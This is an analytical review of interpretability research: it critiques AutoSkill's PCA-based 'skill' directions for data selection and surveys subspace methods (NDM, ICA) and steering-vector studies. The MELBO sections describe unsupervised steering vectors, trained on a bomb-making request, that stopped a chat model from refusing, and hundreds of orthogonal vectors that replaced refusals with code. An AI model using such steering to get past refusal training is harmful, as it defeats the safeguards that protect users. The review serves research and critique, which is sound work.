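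A correlation of 0.73 means that the pilots account for about half of the variance in the full results. This makes them useful for screening and is evidence that the differences between halves are not just noise. The spread of the scores also supports this. Llama's 20 MATH-500 scores have a standard deviation of 2.6 points, while the paper gives the random baseline as 41.38 ± 0.50. If 0.50 is the standard deviation between random halves, the expected best score among 20 random halves is about 42.3, far below 49.25.

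But the pilots were scored on MATH-500, the same benchmark the paper uses for its final results. AutoSkill's entry for Llama was therefore chosen as the best of 20 candidates on a preliminary version of the final test, while the random baseline was not selected this way. In the 1,000-solution setting, the reported score may even be the winning pilot's own score. Shared test problems would also raise the correlation between pilots and full runs, because a half that happened to suit those problems would do well in both. Choosing the direction on other problems would remove this advantage.

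### Opposite halves of the same component

If a component's poles were two distinct skills and the model needed one of them, training on data from that pole should help, and training on data from the opposite pole should help less or do harm. The average scores over the three tests are as follows.

| Component | Llama, positive half | Llama, negative half | Qwen, positive half | Qwen, negative half |
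|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.19 | 41.59 | 46.16 | 45.86 |
| 2 | 44.76 | 41.61 | 45.48 | 47.87 |
| 3 | 42.97 | 40.89 | 49.60 | 43.55 |
| 4 | 40.40 | 41.41 | 50.05 | 50.78 |
| 5 | 41.41 | 41.96 | 47.79 | 50.08 |
| 6 | 41.22 | 44.81 | – | – |
| 7 | 43.32 | 42.48 | – | – |
| 8 | 41.00 | 45.12 | – | – |
| 9 | 43.26 | 45.11 | – | – |
| 10 | 44.12 | 40.80 | – | – |
| Random half | 40.71 | 40.71 | 47.40 | 47.40 |

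In Llama, 19 of the 20 halves beat the random half, including both opposite halves in nine of the ten components. The 20 halves average 42.5, which is 1.8 points above random. Almost any half selected along a component, from either pole, therefore shares some of AutoSkill's 4.4-point advantage.

This result is odd, because the two halves of a component together make up the whole pool, and a random half is a fair sample of both. A more uniform set of solutions may be easier to learn from than a mixed one, or the random baseline may have happened to be low. Qwen's results fit the second explanation better, because its ten halves average 47.7, almost the same as its random half, with six scoring above the random half and four below. Kang and colleagues do not discuss the pattern.

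One of Llama's 20 results is also doubtful. The positive half of component 5 and the negative half of component 4 have identical scores on all three tests (41.12, 71.37 and 11.74). Two different training sets are very unlikely to produce this, so one row is probably a copying error. The duplicate is still in the paper's second version. Neither half is among the best, so an error would hardly affect the main result, but the count of 19 out of 20 includes the doubtful row.

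The gap between the poles is large for some components, such as Llama's eighth (41.00 against 45.12) and Qwen's third (49.60 against 43.55), so these directions clearly separate more useful solutions from less useful ones. The poles of Qwen's fourth component, "Elementary numeric calculations" and "Exploratory geometric proofs", are supposed to be contrasting skills but led to nearly the same improvement. Both poles of Qwen's first component did worse than random selection, even though its activations vary most along this direction, so high variance did not reliably indicate that a direction mattered for training.

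### The labels do not predict the gains

The best half for Llama was labelled "Speculative, ad hoc reasoning", the pole with the broken questions. Someone choosing training data by its description would probably have picked the opposite pole, "Rigorous well-posed higher maths", which was barely better than random. Kang and colleagues could cite this in support of their view, since a direction can be useful to a model even if its human description is unappealing. It is equally possible that the label describes only the examples at the extreme of that half.

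The results on grade-school problems raise the same difficulty, because they are the reverse of what one would expect from the labels. Llama's best GSM8K score, 75.12, came from the half labelled "Deep multi-step, proof-style", and its worst, 63.87, came from "Simple algebraic computations", at the opposite pole of the same component.

Training on data from components with nearly identical labels can also have opposite effects in the same model. The positive poles of Qwen's second and fourth components are both labeled as elementary numeric work. Compared with training on random data, training on the positive half of the second component lowered the average by 1.9 points, while training on the positive half of the fourth raised it by 2.7. The labels don't explain this difference, so a good training result is not evidence that the model has acquired the skill named in the label. Evidence of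 that would be a larger gain on problems that require the skill than on problems that don't.

### Comparisons with human-defined skills

Kang and colleagues conclude that model-native selection outperforms selection by human-defined skills. Only one of the baselines they tested, Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training (STAT), uses an explicit list of such skills. It identifies the skills a model lacks and supplies examples of them. They compared two versions on Qwen, with 10,000 examples each. STAT-Sel takes its examples from the MATH dataset, and STAT-Syn uses new ones generated by GPT-4o-mini.

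| Training data for Qwen | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random solutions from AutoSkill's source | 50.00 | 86.00 | 20.00 | 52.00 |
| STAT-Sel | 31.00 | 49.00 | 7.00 | 29.00 |
| STAT-Syn | 59.00 | 85.00 | 25.00 | 56.33 |
| AutoSkill | 60.75 | 84.50 | 28.01 | 57.75 |

AutoSkill scores 1.4 points higher than STAT-Syn on average. But its solutions come from much stronger reasoning models than GPT-4o-mini, so the two methods differ in the source of their solutions as well as in how they define a skill. The source can affect scores by far more than 1.4 points. STAT-Sel and STAT-Syn both target human-defined skills but differ by 27 points, which Kang and colleagues attribute largely to the short solutions in STAT-Sel.

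Their tests of s1.1, a hand-curated set of about 1,000 problems, support the same conclusion. Llama averaged 38.42 after training on the version with DeepSeek's solutions and 22.08 after training on the version with Gemini's. AutoSkill averaged 39.58 with 1,000 solutions. Sets like s1.1 reflect human judgement about which problems are good, but they aren't selected by skill label either.

A comparison within one pool would avoid this problem, and the paper comes close to making one. Kang and colleagues had a small Qwen model rate each of the 50,000 solutions for properties such as difficulty, correctness and repetitiveness, then trained Llama and Qwen on halves selected by these ratings. People also use difficulty to categorise mathematics, though here a model assigned the ratings. For Llama, the more difficult half reached an average of 43.77, which was better than 15 of the 20 halves selected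 along components and 1.35 points below the best of them.

For Qwen, selecting the more difficult half of the data scored 46.25, worse than random selection. The best simple rule, removing near-duplicates, scored 49.08, which is 1.5 points below AutoSkill. Kang and colleagues argue that such rules are unreliable because the same one can help one model and hurt another. AutoSkill's directions also vary widely in value, but its pilot runs filter out the bad ones, and pilot runs could filter rules based on difficulty, repetition and the other ratings just as well. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same number of candidates and the same screening.

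*Skill-Aware Data Selection and Fine-Tuning for Data-Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) comes closer to the missing comparison. Its method selects 1,000 examples from a single pool of 100,000 by targeting the trained model's weak skills. Over five mathematical benchmarks, it beat random selection by 1.6% for Qwen3-4B and 1.4% for Qwen3-8B. These gains also include the effect of a changed training procedure, which encourages the model to break problems into skills. With 1,000 examples, AutoSkill beat random data by about 2 points for Llama, but on different tests, so the published figures give no clear reason to prefer either kind of skill.

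### Training on clusters of similar texts

Kang and colleagues also clustered the pool of solutions by text embedding and trained Llama on each cluster. With two clusters of 25,000 solutions, Llama averaged 35.25 after training on one and 38.75 after training on the other, both below the 40.71 it averaged after training on the random half. With eight clusters of 4,000 to 7,350 solutions, the averages ranged from 29.08 to 34.25, compared with 31.92 to 33.41 for random samples of 4,000 to 7,000.

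This is some of the better evidence for AutoSkill. Even the worst of its 20 candidates beat both text-based halves, so the result isn't explained by AutoSkill having 20 candidates against a single text-based pair. The result also weakens the idea that a half is easier to learn from whenever it is more uniform. PCA on the text vectors would still be a fairer test.

AutoSkill's three test scores in the table for this comparison average 45.12, the figure given elsewhere. The table lists the average as 40.45, slightly below random, which is an arithmetic or typing error.

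### Components borrowed from another model

If the right skills are specific to each model, Llama's components should guide Qwen's training less well than Qwen's own. Kang and colleagues tested this with 25,000 solutions. Qwen averaged 50.61 with its own components and 50.78 with Llama's. It scored about 2 points higher on GSM8K with Llama's components and 1.4 points higher on AMC with its own.

The paper acknowledges no sign of a significant advantage from using a model's own skills rather than another model's. It suggests that models may share some patterns and transferable skills, and argues that this complements its central claim because the shared skills still differ substantially from human-defined ones. This explanation fits GPT-5's full descriptions, in which the two models' leading components look similar. But it gives up part of the original argument against human labels, which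 was that they are the same for every model. If Llama's components work equally well for Qwen, selecting data for Qwen does not need to start from Qwen's activations. The similarity could come from a common way of reasoning or from the structure of the 50,000 texts that both models processed.

The table for this experiment is also unreliable. The row for Llama's components (54.50, 75.56 and 22.28 on the three tests) is identical to the result for the negative half of Qwen's fourth component. The row for Qwen's components matches none of the results published for Qwen's ten halves. The two labels may have been swapped. If so, the conclusion still holds, because the two rows have almost equal averages. If the Llama row was instead copied by mistake, the paper contains no result for Llama's components.

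### Steering along the first component

Each AutoSkill component covers all layers, so for Llama it splits into 32 slices, one per layer. To steer the model, Kang and colleagues multiply the component by a strength α and write each slice into its layer's bias, a set of constants that the layer adds to its output. Llama's architecture leaves these constants unused, so the edited model keeps the same structure and runs on standard software without slowing down.

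This procedure may not move the activations exactly along the component. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the offsets from all earlier layers are still present at the last layer. The shift there is roughly the sum of 32 slices, but the component specifies only the last slice.

The published results are for the first component, which runs from symbolic calculus to conceptual discrete reasoning. Besides Pass@1, they include Pass@8, the percentage of problems for which at least one of eight answers is correct.

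| Strength α | Pass@1, towards positive pole | Pass@8, towards positive pole | Pass@1, towards negative pole | Pass@8, towards negative pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 41.38 | 71.00 | 41.38 | 71.00 |
| 0.1 | 42.25 | 75.07 | 41.75 | 73.05 |
| 0.2 | 43.12 | 75.79 | 41.75 | 72.72 |
| 0.3 | 42.84 | 74.53 | 41.34 | 74.20 |
| 0.5 | 40.12 | 72.54 | 39.75 | 73.14 |

The largest gain in Pass@8 is 4.8 points, nearly as much as training on the positive half achieved (76.00). The largest gain in Pass@1 is 1.7 points, compared with 4.9 from training.

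Pass@8 rose in all eight settings, including those that pushed the model in the opposite direction. If the gain came from strengthening symbolic calculus, weakening it should not have helped. Any moderate disturbance may help a little, or the baseline of 71.00 may have been low by chance, which would make all eight settings look better. Steering by the same amount along random directions would test the first explanation, and repeated baseline runs would test the second.

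The entropy of the answers, a measure of how unpredictable the model's choice of tokens is, fell steadily with stronger steering towards the positive pole and rose steadily with stronger steering towards the negative pole. The direction therefore does have an effect that depends on its sign. The entropy values run into the thousands, so they are probably sums over whole answers, and changes in answer length could explain some of the effect.

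It is also unclear which model was steered. The table's title names Llama3-8B-Instruct, but the unmodified model scored 23.0 on MATH-500. The table's baseline of 41.38 ± 0.50 is exactly the score of the copy trained on 25,000 random solutions, so the steering was probably applied to that copy. If so, the table shows a small improvement to a model that already had mathematical training, not what steering could do instead of that training.

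### Selecting jailbreak prompts for refusal training

In the safety study, Kang and colleagues trained a Mistral model to refuse harmful requests, using between 50 and 100 of their 1,494 jailbreak prompts. They described each prompt by its position on 25 principal components, then repeatedly added the prompt furthest from those already chosen, which spread the selection across the space. They tested the model on two sets of 2,000 harmful requests and compared the results with those from training on randomly chosen prompts.

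AutoSkill's selection led to more refusals in all 12 comparisons, by 5 to 37 per 2,000 requests. With 100 prompts, the model refused 498 requests in one set and 940 in the other, compared with 461 and 905 after random selection. In absolute numbers, the benefit was larger with 100 prompts than with 50 on both sets, although the paper describes it as greatest with the fewest prompts.

The result supports choosing varied prompts by their activations, but it provides no evidence about individual skill directions. The method uses only the distances between prompts, which do not change when the 25 axes are rotated, so any other orthogonal axes for the same space would have selected the same prompts. The experiment also does not show that variety in activations is better than variety in wording, because it compared the method only with random choice. Applying the same furthest-first rule to text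 embeddings would test that.

### Missing controls

The training results make it likely that a solution's position in activation space carries information about whether it is useful. Three further controls would show whether this depends on the principal components themselves, or on their status as skills. Each control only requires ranking the same pool differently, and Kang and colleagues have published their code.

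One control is to split the pool of solutions in half along random directions. Most of the variance lies in a few components, so a random direction ranks the solutions mainly by an arbitrary mixture of those components. If the best of 20 halves chosen this way also reached about 45 for Llama, the gain would come from screening many different halves, and PCA would add little.

A more specific test would compare the original components with a rotated basis. Rotating Llama's ten components within the space they span gives ten new orthogonal directions that account for the same total variance and meet AutoSkill's three requirements for skills equally well. If training results were equal for both sets, that would support the ten-dimensional space as a useful summary of the pool, but would give no reason to call the original ten axes the model's skills.

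To compare AutoSkill with human categories, Kang and colleagues would need to select training data from the same 50,000 solutions by human labels. They already have subject labels, which they used to colour their plot. They could form 20 halves of the data from combinations of subjects and difficulty levels, screen them with pilot runs, and choose the winner using problems that are not in the final test. If that half performed as well as AutoSkill's, the training results would no longer favour model-native skills over human ones, even though both would beat random selection.

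## Splitting activation space into learned orthogonal subspaces

An alternative to PCA's single directions is to look for subspaces of several dimensions without fixing the axes inside them. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) does this with neighbor distance minimization (NDM). NDM learns a rotation of the entire activation space at one layer, without labels, and divides the rotated space into orthogonal subspaces. The aim is to make these subspaces statistically independent.

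### Uncorrelated and independent scores

Two scores are uncorrelated if they have no linear relationship. They are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other, which is a stronger condition. Suppose again that a model has perpendicular directions for algebra and proof. Each text scores +1 or −1 on each direction, and all four combinations are equally common. The table also gives each text's scores on the sum and difference of the two directions, each scaled to length 1.

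| Algebra | Proof | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

The algebra and proof scores are independent. The sum and difference scores are uncorrelated and also have variance 1, so PCA cannot distinguish between the two pairs of axes. But the sum and difference scores are not independent, because the difference must be 0 whenever the sum is not. A method that finds independent axes would therefore recover algebra and proof.

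Such a method would fail if the two scores followed normal distributions with equal variance, because every rotation would then give independent scores. Independent component analysis (ICA) therefore rescales the data to remove all correlations, then searches for directions whose scores look as little like a normal distribution as possible. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to three small language models, and it consistently did better than PCA in tests that read a labelled concept from a few components. ICA returns single directions, which are generally not perpendicular in the original space because of the rescaling. NDM finds perpendicular subspaces instead of single directions.

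### How NDM learns the blocks

NDM uses the activations of single tokens, while AutoSkill averages over whole solutions. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 768 numbers per activation, it works as follows:

1. Multiply every activation by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the space without changing any distances.
2. Cut the resulting 768 numbers into consecutive blocks, starting with 24 blocks of 32.
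3. Within each block, find every activation's nearest neighbour, using only that block's numbers. An activation can have a different neighbour in each block.
4. Adjust R in small steps to reduce the average distance to these neighbours, added up over all blocks.
5. At regular intervals, estimate the mutual information between every two blocks, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Divide it by the pair's total number of dimensions and merge the pairs with the highest values above a threshold. Stop when no pair exceeds it.

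Step 4 solves

min over R of (1/N) Σₛ Σₙ ‖ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ − ĥₙ*⁽ˢ⁾‖, subject to RᵀR = I,

where ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is block *s* of the rotated activation *n*, and n* is its nearest neighbour in that block. Step 5 determines the number and size of the blocks. The best run on GPT-2 Small ended with 11 to 13 blocks per layer.

Entropy, a measure of how spread out values are, links short distances to independence. Points with close neighbours have low entropy. The dependence between blocks, called total correlation, is the sum of the blocks' entropies minus the entropy of the whole space. Rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole space, so lowering the blocks' summed entropy makes them less dependent. Huang and Hahn call this interpretation heuristic. NDM minimises the distances themselves, whereas standard entropy estimates use their logarithms.

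### Why the right partition has closer neighbours

In an example based on the paper's three-dimensional illustration, a model represents the language of a text with three arrows in the horizontal plane, 120 degrees apart, for English, French and German. It represents tone on the vertical axis, with formal up and informal down. Every text has one language and one tone, chosen independently, each with a strength between 0 and 1.

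Three languages share two dimensions here. Storing more features than a model has dimensions is called superposition. It does little harm in this case because no text is in two languages at once.

The right partition separates the plane from the vertical axis. Within the plane, all texts lie on three lines, and on the vertical axis they lie on one. A wrong partition could combine the English direction with the vertical axis and leave the remaining horizontal direction on its own. In the combined block, texts have every mixture of language strength and tone, so they spread over an area and neighbours are further apart. With 1,000 texts and evenly distributed strengths, the average neighbour distances of the two blocks add up to about 0.0025 for the right partition and 0.027 for the wrong one.

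Huang and Hahn tested this idea on a small network that compresses 40 features into 12 numbers and reconstructs them. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one feature per group active at a time. The trained network had placed the two groups in perpendicular subspaces, and NDM recovered these as two six-dimensional blocks from the activations alone. It also found the right number and sizes of blocks when there were four groups. With 160 or 400 features, the partition was close to correct, but a few blocks mixed features from different groups because the optimisation got stuck.

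The groups' directions were less perpendicular when the groups were active together less often. When each group was inactive 75% of the time, their directions were no longer fully at right angles. When the network had only 10 dimensions for four groups, two of the groups overlapped.

Two skills that a model often uses in the same text resemble language and tone, so they should end up in separate perpendicular blocks. Skills could share a block without being perpendicular if the model almost never uses them together, as with English and French. AutoSkill's assumption that separate skills are orthogonal is therefore more plausible for skills that often occur together than for skills that rarely do.

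In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found a similar arrangement in small transformers trained on sequences generated by five independent hidden processes. Representing every combination of the five would take 242 dimensions, while five perpendicular two-dimensional subspaces would take only 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance. The subspaces were only approximately perpendicular, since the processes needed 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when counted together. The processes were independent by design, but the skills behind natural text may not be independent.

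### Tests on known circuits

GPT-2 Small is a useful test case because earlier researchers had worked out how it solves two simple tasks, including what information it passes on at each layer. In one task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the other, it continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

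Huang and Hahn used subspace patching, in which they ran the model on a prompt containing two names but replaced the contents of one block with those from an altered prompt, for example one with the names in reverse order. If a single block holds the relevant information, patching it should change the answer far more than patching any other.

They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all blocks have the same effect and close to 1 if only one block has an effect. They consider values above 0.6 satisfactory. The averages below cover five pieces of information, such as the previous token or the position of the subject's name. For each, they calculated the coefficient from the raw effects, the effects per dimension and the effects per unit of variance.

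| How the space was divided | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| NDM | 0.71 |
| Clusters of sparse autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| PCA, highest-variance directions in the smallest blocks | 0.38 |
| PCA, highest-variance directions in the largest blocks | 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| The model's original coordinates | 0.21 |

In the task about years, patching one 64-dimensional block lowered the probability of a valid answer by 29.7 percentage points, while no other block lowered it by more than 5.4. NDM did worse on the subject's name, where the coefficient for the raw effects was 0.50.

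The 0.71 comes from the best of 24 settings, which Huang and Hahn chose using these same five tests. But the advantage over PCA does not depend on this choice, because even the worst setting scored 0.52. With the same settings but different training text, NDM scored 0.61. The PCA results do not test AutoSkill directly, because they come from single tokens of general text and combine dozens of components into each block.

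*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching can also mislead, producing the expected change in output by activating a pathway that is dormant in normal use. Huang and Hahn respond that NDM reduces dependence between blocks and does not search for large patching effects, so contents from different prompts can be combined without creating abnormal activations. This defence is reasonable, and the measured mutual information between blocks fell considerably, but Huang and Hahn used patching results to choose the settings.

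They also tested two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, on prompts that contradict what the models know. One prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asks the model to complete the same sentence about Planck. Qwen repeated the false answer in such prompts about 60% of the time. This rose to 100% when they replaced the contents of a 256-dimensional block with those from a prompt about an invented person, about whom Qwen has no stored knowledge.

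When they replaced only the first mention of the name, which prevents copying from the text, patching the same block did not change how often Qwen gave the correct answer. A different block, with 64 dimensions, affected copying but not recall. In the PCA, random and original-coordinate partitions, blocks that affected either copying or recall usually affected both.

### What the blocks encode

To interpret a block, Huang and Hahn took one token's activation, searched about 1.2 million others for those pointing in a similar direction within the block, and looked for what their texts had in common. For the word "a" in a passage about a software licence, four blocks at layer 4 of GPT-2 Small encoded, respectively, the current word "a", the previous word "under", the position in the text (around 118), and the topic of licences and permission.

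They interpreted every block at two layers:

| Content | Blocks at layer 4 | Blocks at layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| The most recent words | 5 | 5 |
| The previous token | 1 | – |
| Whether the current token is a repetition | 1 | – |
| What followed an earlier occurrence of the current token | – | 1 |
| Topic | 1 | 1 |
| Position in the text | 1 | 1 |
| Grammatical role | – | 1 |
| No clear interpretation | 2 | 4 |

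At layer 4, the five blocks for recent words take up two-thirds of the 768 dimensions. Some of the blocks' interpretations are approximate. For example, the repetition block encodes repetition when an uncommon token recurs but otherwise encodes the current token. Huang and Hahn suspect it mixes two blocks that NDM failed to separate.

A block can also affect the output without being easy to interpret. At layer 8, the block with the largest effect in the subject-position test looked almost uninterpretable in ordinary text, with nearly all its activations pointing in the same direction.

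### Variables rather than skills

Huang and Hahn compare the blocks to variables in a computer program, and the directions inside a block to the variable's possible values. For example, a variable for the previous token can hold "under" or "the", but not both at once, and it has the same role in every text. They hope to trace how the model's weights read from some blocks and write to others, which would describe the computation for all inputs.

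The comparison fits the blocks for the current token, previous token and position well. It also shows the limit of a single PCA component, which is one axis with only two ends, whereas a block can hold many values. Fel, Kowal and Byun likewise found that most concepts in vision models take up several dimensions. A tree, for instance, varies in size, species and season.

However, NDM does not identify any directions within a block, because rotating a block internally leaves all its neighbour distances unchanged. It therefore cannot confirm or replace a list of individual skill directions like AutoSkill's.

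Most of the blocks describe the current token and its context, and none is a capability in the ordinary sense. In the task about years, the block holds the number 32, and layers 8 to 11 compare it with other years. The block contains the skill's input, while the skill itself depends on the weights that use that input.

The two Qwen blocks come closer to representing skills, because recalling a fact and copying from a text are things a model does. But Huang and Hahn caution that the underlying circuits are unknown. The blocks might hold supporting information, such as the person's name or the fact that it appears twice.

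They tested the blocks on GPT-2 Small against variables that earlier researchers had found inside the model, so a high score means the blocks match a known mechanism. They did not compare any blocks with human categories of ability, such as school subjects, benchmark task types or cognitive domains.

Huang and Hahn also consider the partition too coarse. Blocks start with at least 32 dimensions and can only grow by merging. A variable with few possible values, such as positive or negative sentiment, probably needs far fewer dimensions and would share its block with other information. The same would apply to a simple signal for the kind of task the model is doing. Huang and Hahn also tried repeatedly splitting the space instead, but in early experiments this took longer and gave no better results.

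### Subspaces for functions chosen beforehand

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) started with human-defined functions and searched for a subspace for each. For language models, they chose syntax and meaning. They trained a transformation to place paraphrases close together in one subspace, and sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words close together in another. A third subspace holds everything else.

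They compared three types of transformation: reordering the existing coordinates, rotating the space, and applying a more flexible linear map that does not preserve right angles. The scores below measure each block's advantage over the other in retrieving the right kind of sentence. A score of 0 means no advantage, and 1 means the other block never succeeds.

| Transformation | Syntax block | Meaning block |
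|---|---|---|
| Reordering coordinates | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Flexible linear map | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Rotation therefore separates the two categories almost as well as the more flexible map. But in Swin-Base, a vision model, the flexible map separated the content of images from their style about twice as well as a rotation, which must keep the subspaces at right angles.

These results show that perpendicular subspaces can match human-defined categories when the training targets those categories, but not that an unsupervised method such as NDM would find the same subspaces. The language results also rely on retrieval, so they do not establish whether the model uses the two blocks separately.

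Saha and colleagues tested this in small recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. In networks whose individual units showed no specialisation, removing one learned subspace mainly impaired the task of responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and removing another mainly impaired the task of judging which of two stimuli was stronger. This is closer to a match between subspaces and skills than anything in the NDM study, but the researchers specified both tasks in advance and the networks were far simpler than a language model.

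## Whether orthogonal directions are distinct skills

Saha and colleagues trained their two subspaces to capture syntax and meaning, so they had a reason besides orthogonality to call them different. Kang and colleagues infer from orthogonality itself that a set of skills cannot contain redundancy. Two cases test this inference. In the first, hundreds of orthogonal vectors all make a model do the same thing. In the second, probes for three different requirements are almost orthogonal, but so are most random vectors.

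### Finding steering vectors without naming a behaviour

Researchers usually build a steering vector from contrasting examples, such as polite and rude answers. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced a method called MELBO that needs only a prompt. It adds a vector θ of fixed length R at an early layer, then adjusts θ to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form, it solves

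max over θ of Σₜ ‖zₜ(θ) − zₜ(0)‖², subject to ‖θ‖ = R,

where zₜ(θ) is the later activation at token *t* with the vector added. Different random starting points lead to different solutions.

MELBO rests on the idea that a vector with an unusually large effect for its length must lie along directions the model uses in its computation. Random vectors of the same length usually only change the wording of the answer. One MELBO vector, trained on a single arithmetic problem, made a small Qwen model reason step by step, which raised its accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%. The method can therefore find something close to a skill. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a replication on a small Llama model, trained 128 vectors and found several that matched recognisable features.

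MELBO can also require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, to encourage variety. Mack and Turner trained 32 such vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat, using a request for bomb-making instructions as the prompt. Most only changed the wording of the model's refusal. Two made the model treat the request as a question about a fantasy game, and two others stopped it from refusing.

In reply to a reader, Mack compared how two vectors from the refusal experiment changed activations at the later layer. The vectors were orthogonal at the early layer, where they entered the model, but the changes they caused had a cosine similarity of 0.52. Mack suggested that penalising similar changes at the later layer might produce more variety than requiring orthogonal vectors at the early one.

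### More than 800 perpendicular vectors that write code

In summer 2024, jacob g w, a participant in the AI safety research programme MATS, reported on the forum LessWrong that many perpendicular vectors can produce very similar behaviour. The starting point was a MELBO vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python code. Asked how to build a bomb, the steered model neither refused nor gave instructions, but wrote a Python class called "Bomb". The search for more vectors worked as follows:

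1. Add the original vector at layer 8 and record the activations at layer 16, averaged over the tokens of the prompt.
2. Adjust a new vector at layer 8 until it produces nearly the same average at layer 16.
3. After every adjustment, remove any part of the new vector that points along the original or along a vector already found. The result is perpendicular to all of them.
4. Add the new vector to the list and start again.

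This model's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 vectors can be mutually orthogonal. The forum user read the steered outputs and found that most vectors up to the high 800s produced code, mainly in Python. From about the 1,030th vector, most outputs were refusals or ordinary answers to the harmful request, and by the 1,300th nearly all were refusals.

A numerical check gave a similar result. It measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, between the model's next-token probabilities under each new vector and those under the original. The divergence stayed close to 0 until about the 700th vector. The check covered only the last token of the prompt used to train the vectors, but the forum user reported that the coding behaviour also appeared on other prompts.

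The new vectors had to be much longer than the original, about 20 compared with 7. When the forum user shortened some of them to length 7, the model went back to refusing. A search that optimises for the same effect can also find duplicates that the model never uses on its own. So although the result shows that exactly perpendicular vectors can have the same effect on the model, it doesn't show that the model has 800 separate coding skills or that AutoSkill's components are duplicates of each other.

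AutoSkill's published steering results cover only its first component, so they cannot show whether perpendicular components have different effects. Steering along each of the ten Llama components and measuring accuracy on several types of problem would test this.

### Why different vectors can have the same effect

Two orthogonal directions can have the same effect on a model's output. For example, suppose activations have two dimensions and the later layers respond only to the first. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but adding either one to an activation raises its first coordinate by 1, so both change the output in the same way.

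Some readers of the forum post suggested that each code vector contains a small amount of one true coding direction, plus a large part that does little. The squared cosines between any direction and a set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so if 800 vectors are equally aligned with the coding direction, each can have a cosine of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. A vector of length 20 would then have a component of at most about 0.7 along the coding direction, which is a tenth of the original vector's length. This would help explain why the new vectors had to be so long.

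Averaging the vectors tests this explanation. The average of 20 vectors should still produce code, because averaging keeps the shared component at full size while shrinking the rest. Instead, it produced a refusal. Another reader pointed out that the average of *n* perpendicular vectors of equal length is shorter than each vector by a factor of √*n*. For 20 vectors of length 20, the average has a length of about 4.5, and single vectors had already failed at length 7. When the forum user scaled the averages back up, they produced code again. A shared direction may therefore be part of the explanation, but a purely linear effect would have survived in the unscaled average.

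The forum user had two other hypotheses. One is that the model stores a common feature such as code in several places to combine it with many other features. This fits the results for two rarer behaviours, writing science problems and answering as an alien species, where fewer vectors closely reproduced the original's next-token probabilities. But the forum user doubted that a model would need 800 copies. The other is that the vectors push the model into states that never occur in normal use. That would fit their unusual length, but it would not easily explain why they work across prompts or why their number differs between behaviours. The post does not check whether any of the vectors are strongly present when the model writes code unprompted, which would help to decide between the two hypotheses.

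Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) generalize the argument about ignored directions in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Adding a small steering vector v changes the model's output scores by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some other vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Their proof holds only under this linear approximation. J also depends on the prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt's scores may affect another's.

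Their main experiment is weaker evidence than it may appear. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, including formality and sentiment, then added a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector. The trait scores differed by an average of only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. This does not show that a perpendicular vector would work on its own, because the combined vector still contains the whole original vector.

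When the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it shifted Qwen's next-token scores 85% to 105% as much as the steering vector had, and Llama's 54% to 84% as much. Most random directions therefore affect these models' output scores, even if they have little influence on a particular trait.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared vectors obtained by averaging contrasting examples with vectors obtained by PCA. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations. This is closer to what the forum post found, although the difference would also be small if neither vector had much effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that, in Llama 2, seven ways of wording the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in distinct directions but performed similarly across 36 sets of questions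 about a model's behaviour and personality. Different vectors for one behaviour can therefore arise even when no one is searching for duplicates.

### Probes for three tool-use requirements

The second case begins with human-defined categories. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, asked whether a model's activations contain information about what a user's request requires, before the model starts its answer. Their framework, TACIT, asks three yes-or-no questions about each request:

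- Does it need external information, such as a footballer's current club, or is the information in the request or in what the model already knows?
- Does it need a transformation, such as a calculation or comparison, or only a lookup?
- Does it change the world, for example by booking a flight, or only ask for information?

The answers give eight classes of request. For example, "Calculate an 18% tip and add the total to my expense report" needs no external information, but it requires a transformation and changes something in the world.

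Choo and colleagues trained probes on 1,600 requests, 200 per class. Half came mainly from existing benchmarks. The other half came from scenarios that each contained one request of every class, so that the topic would not reveal the class. For each of the three questions, they trained a logistic regression at every layer on the activation at the last token of the prompt, and kept the layer that did best on 160 other requests.

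They then tested the probes on 920 new requests, including 400 from topics absent from the training scenarios. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probes were correct on all three questions for 92.50% to 94.78% of requests. When the models classified the same requests in words, after seeing four examples, they scored 54% to 69%. The paper's title refers to this gap, but the comparison is uneven because the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled examples.

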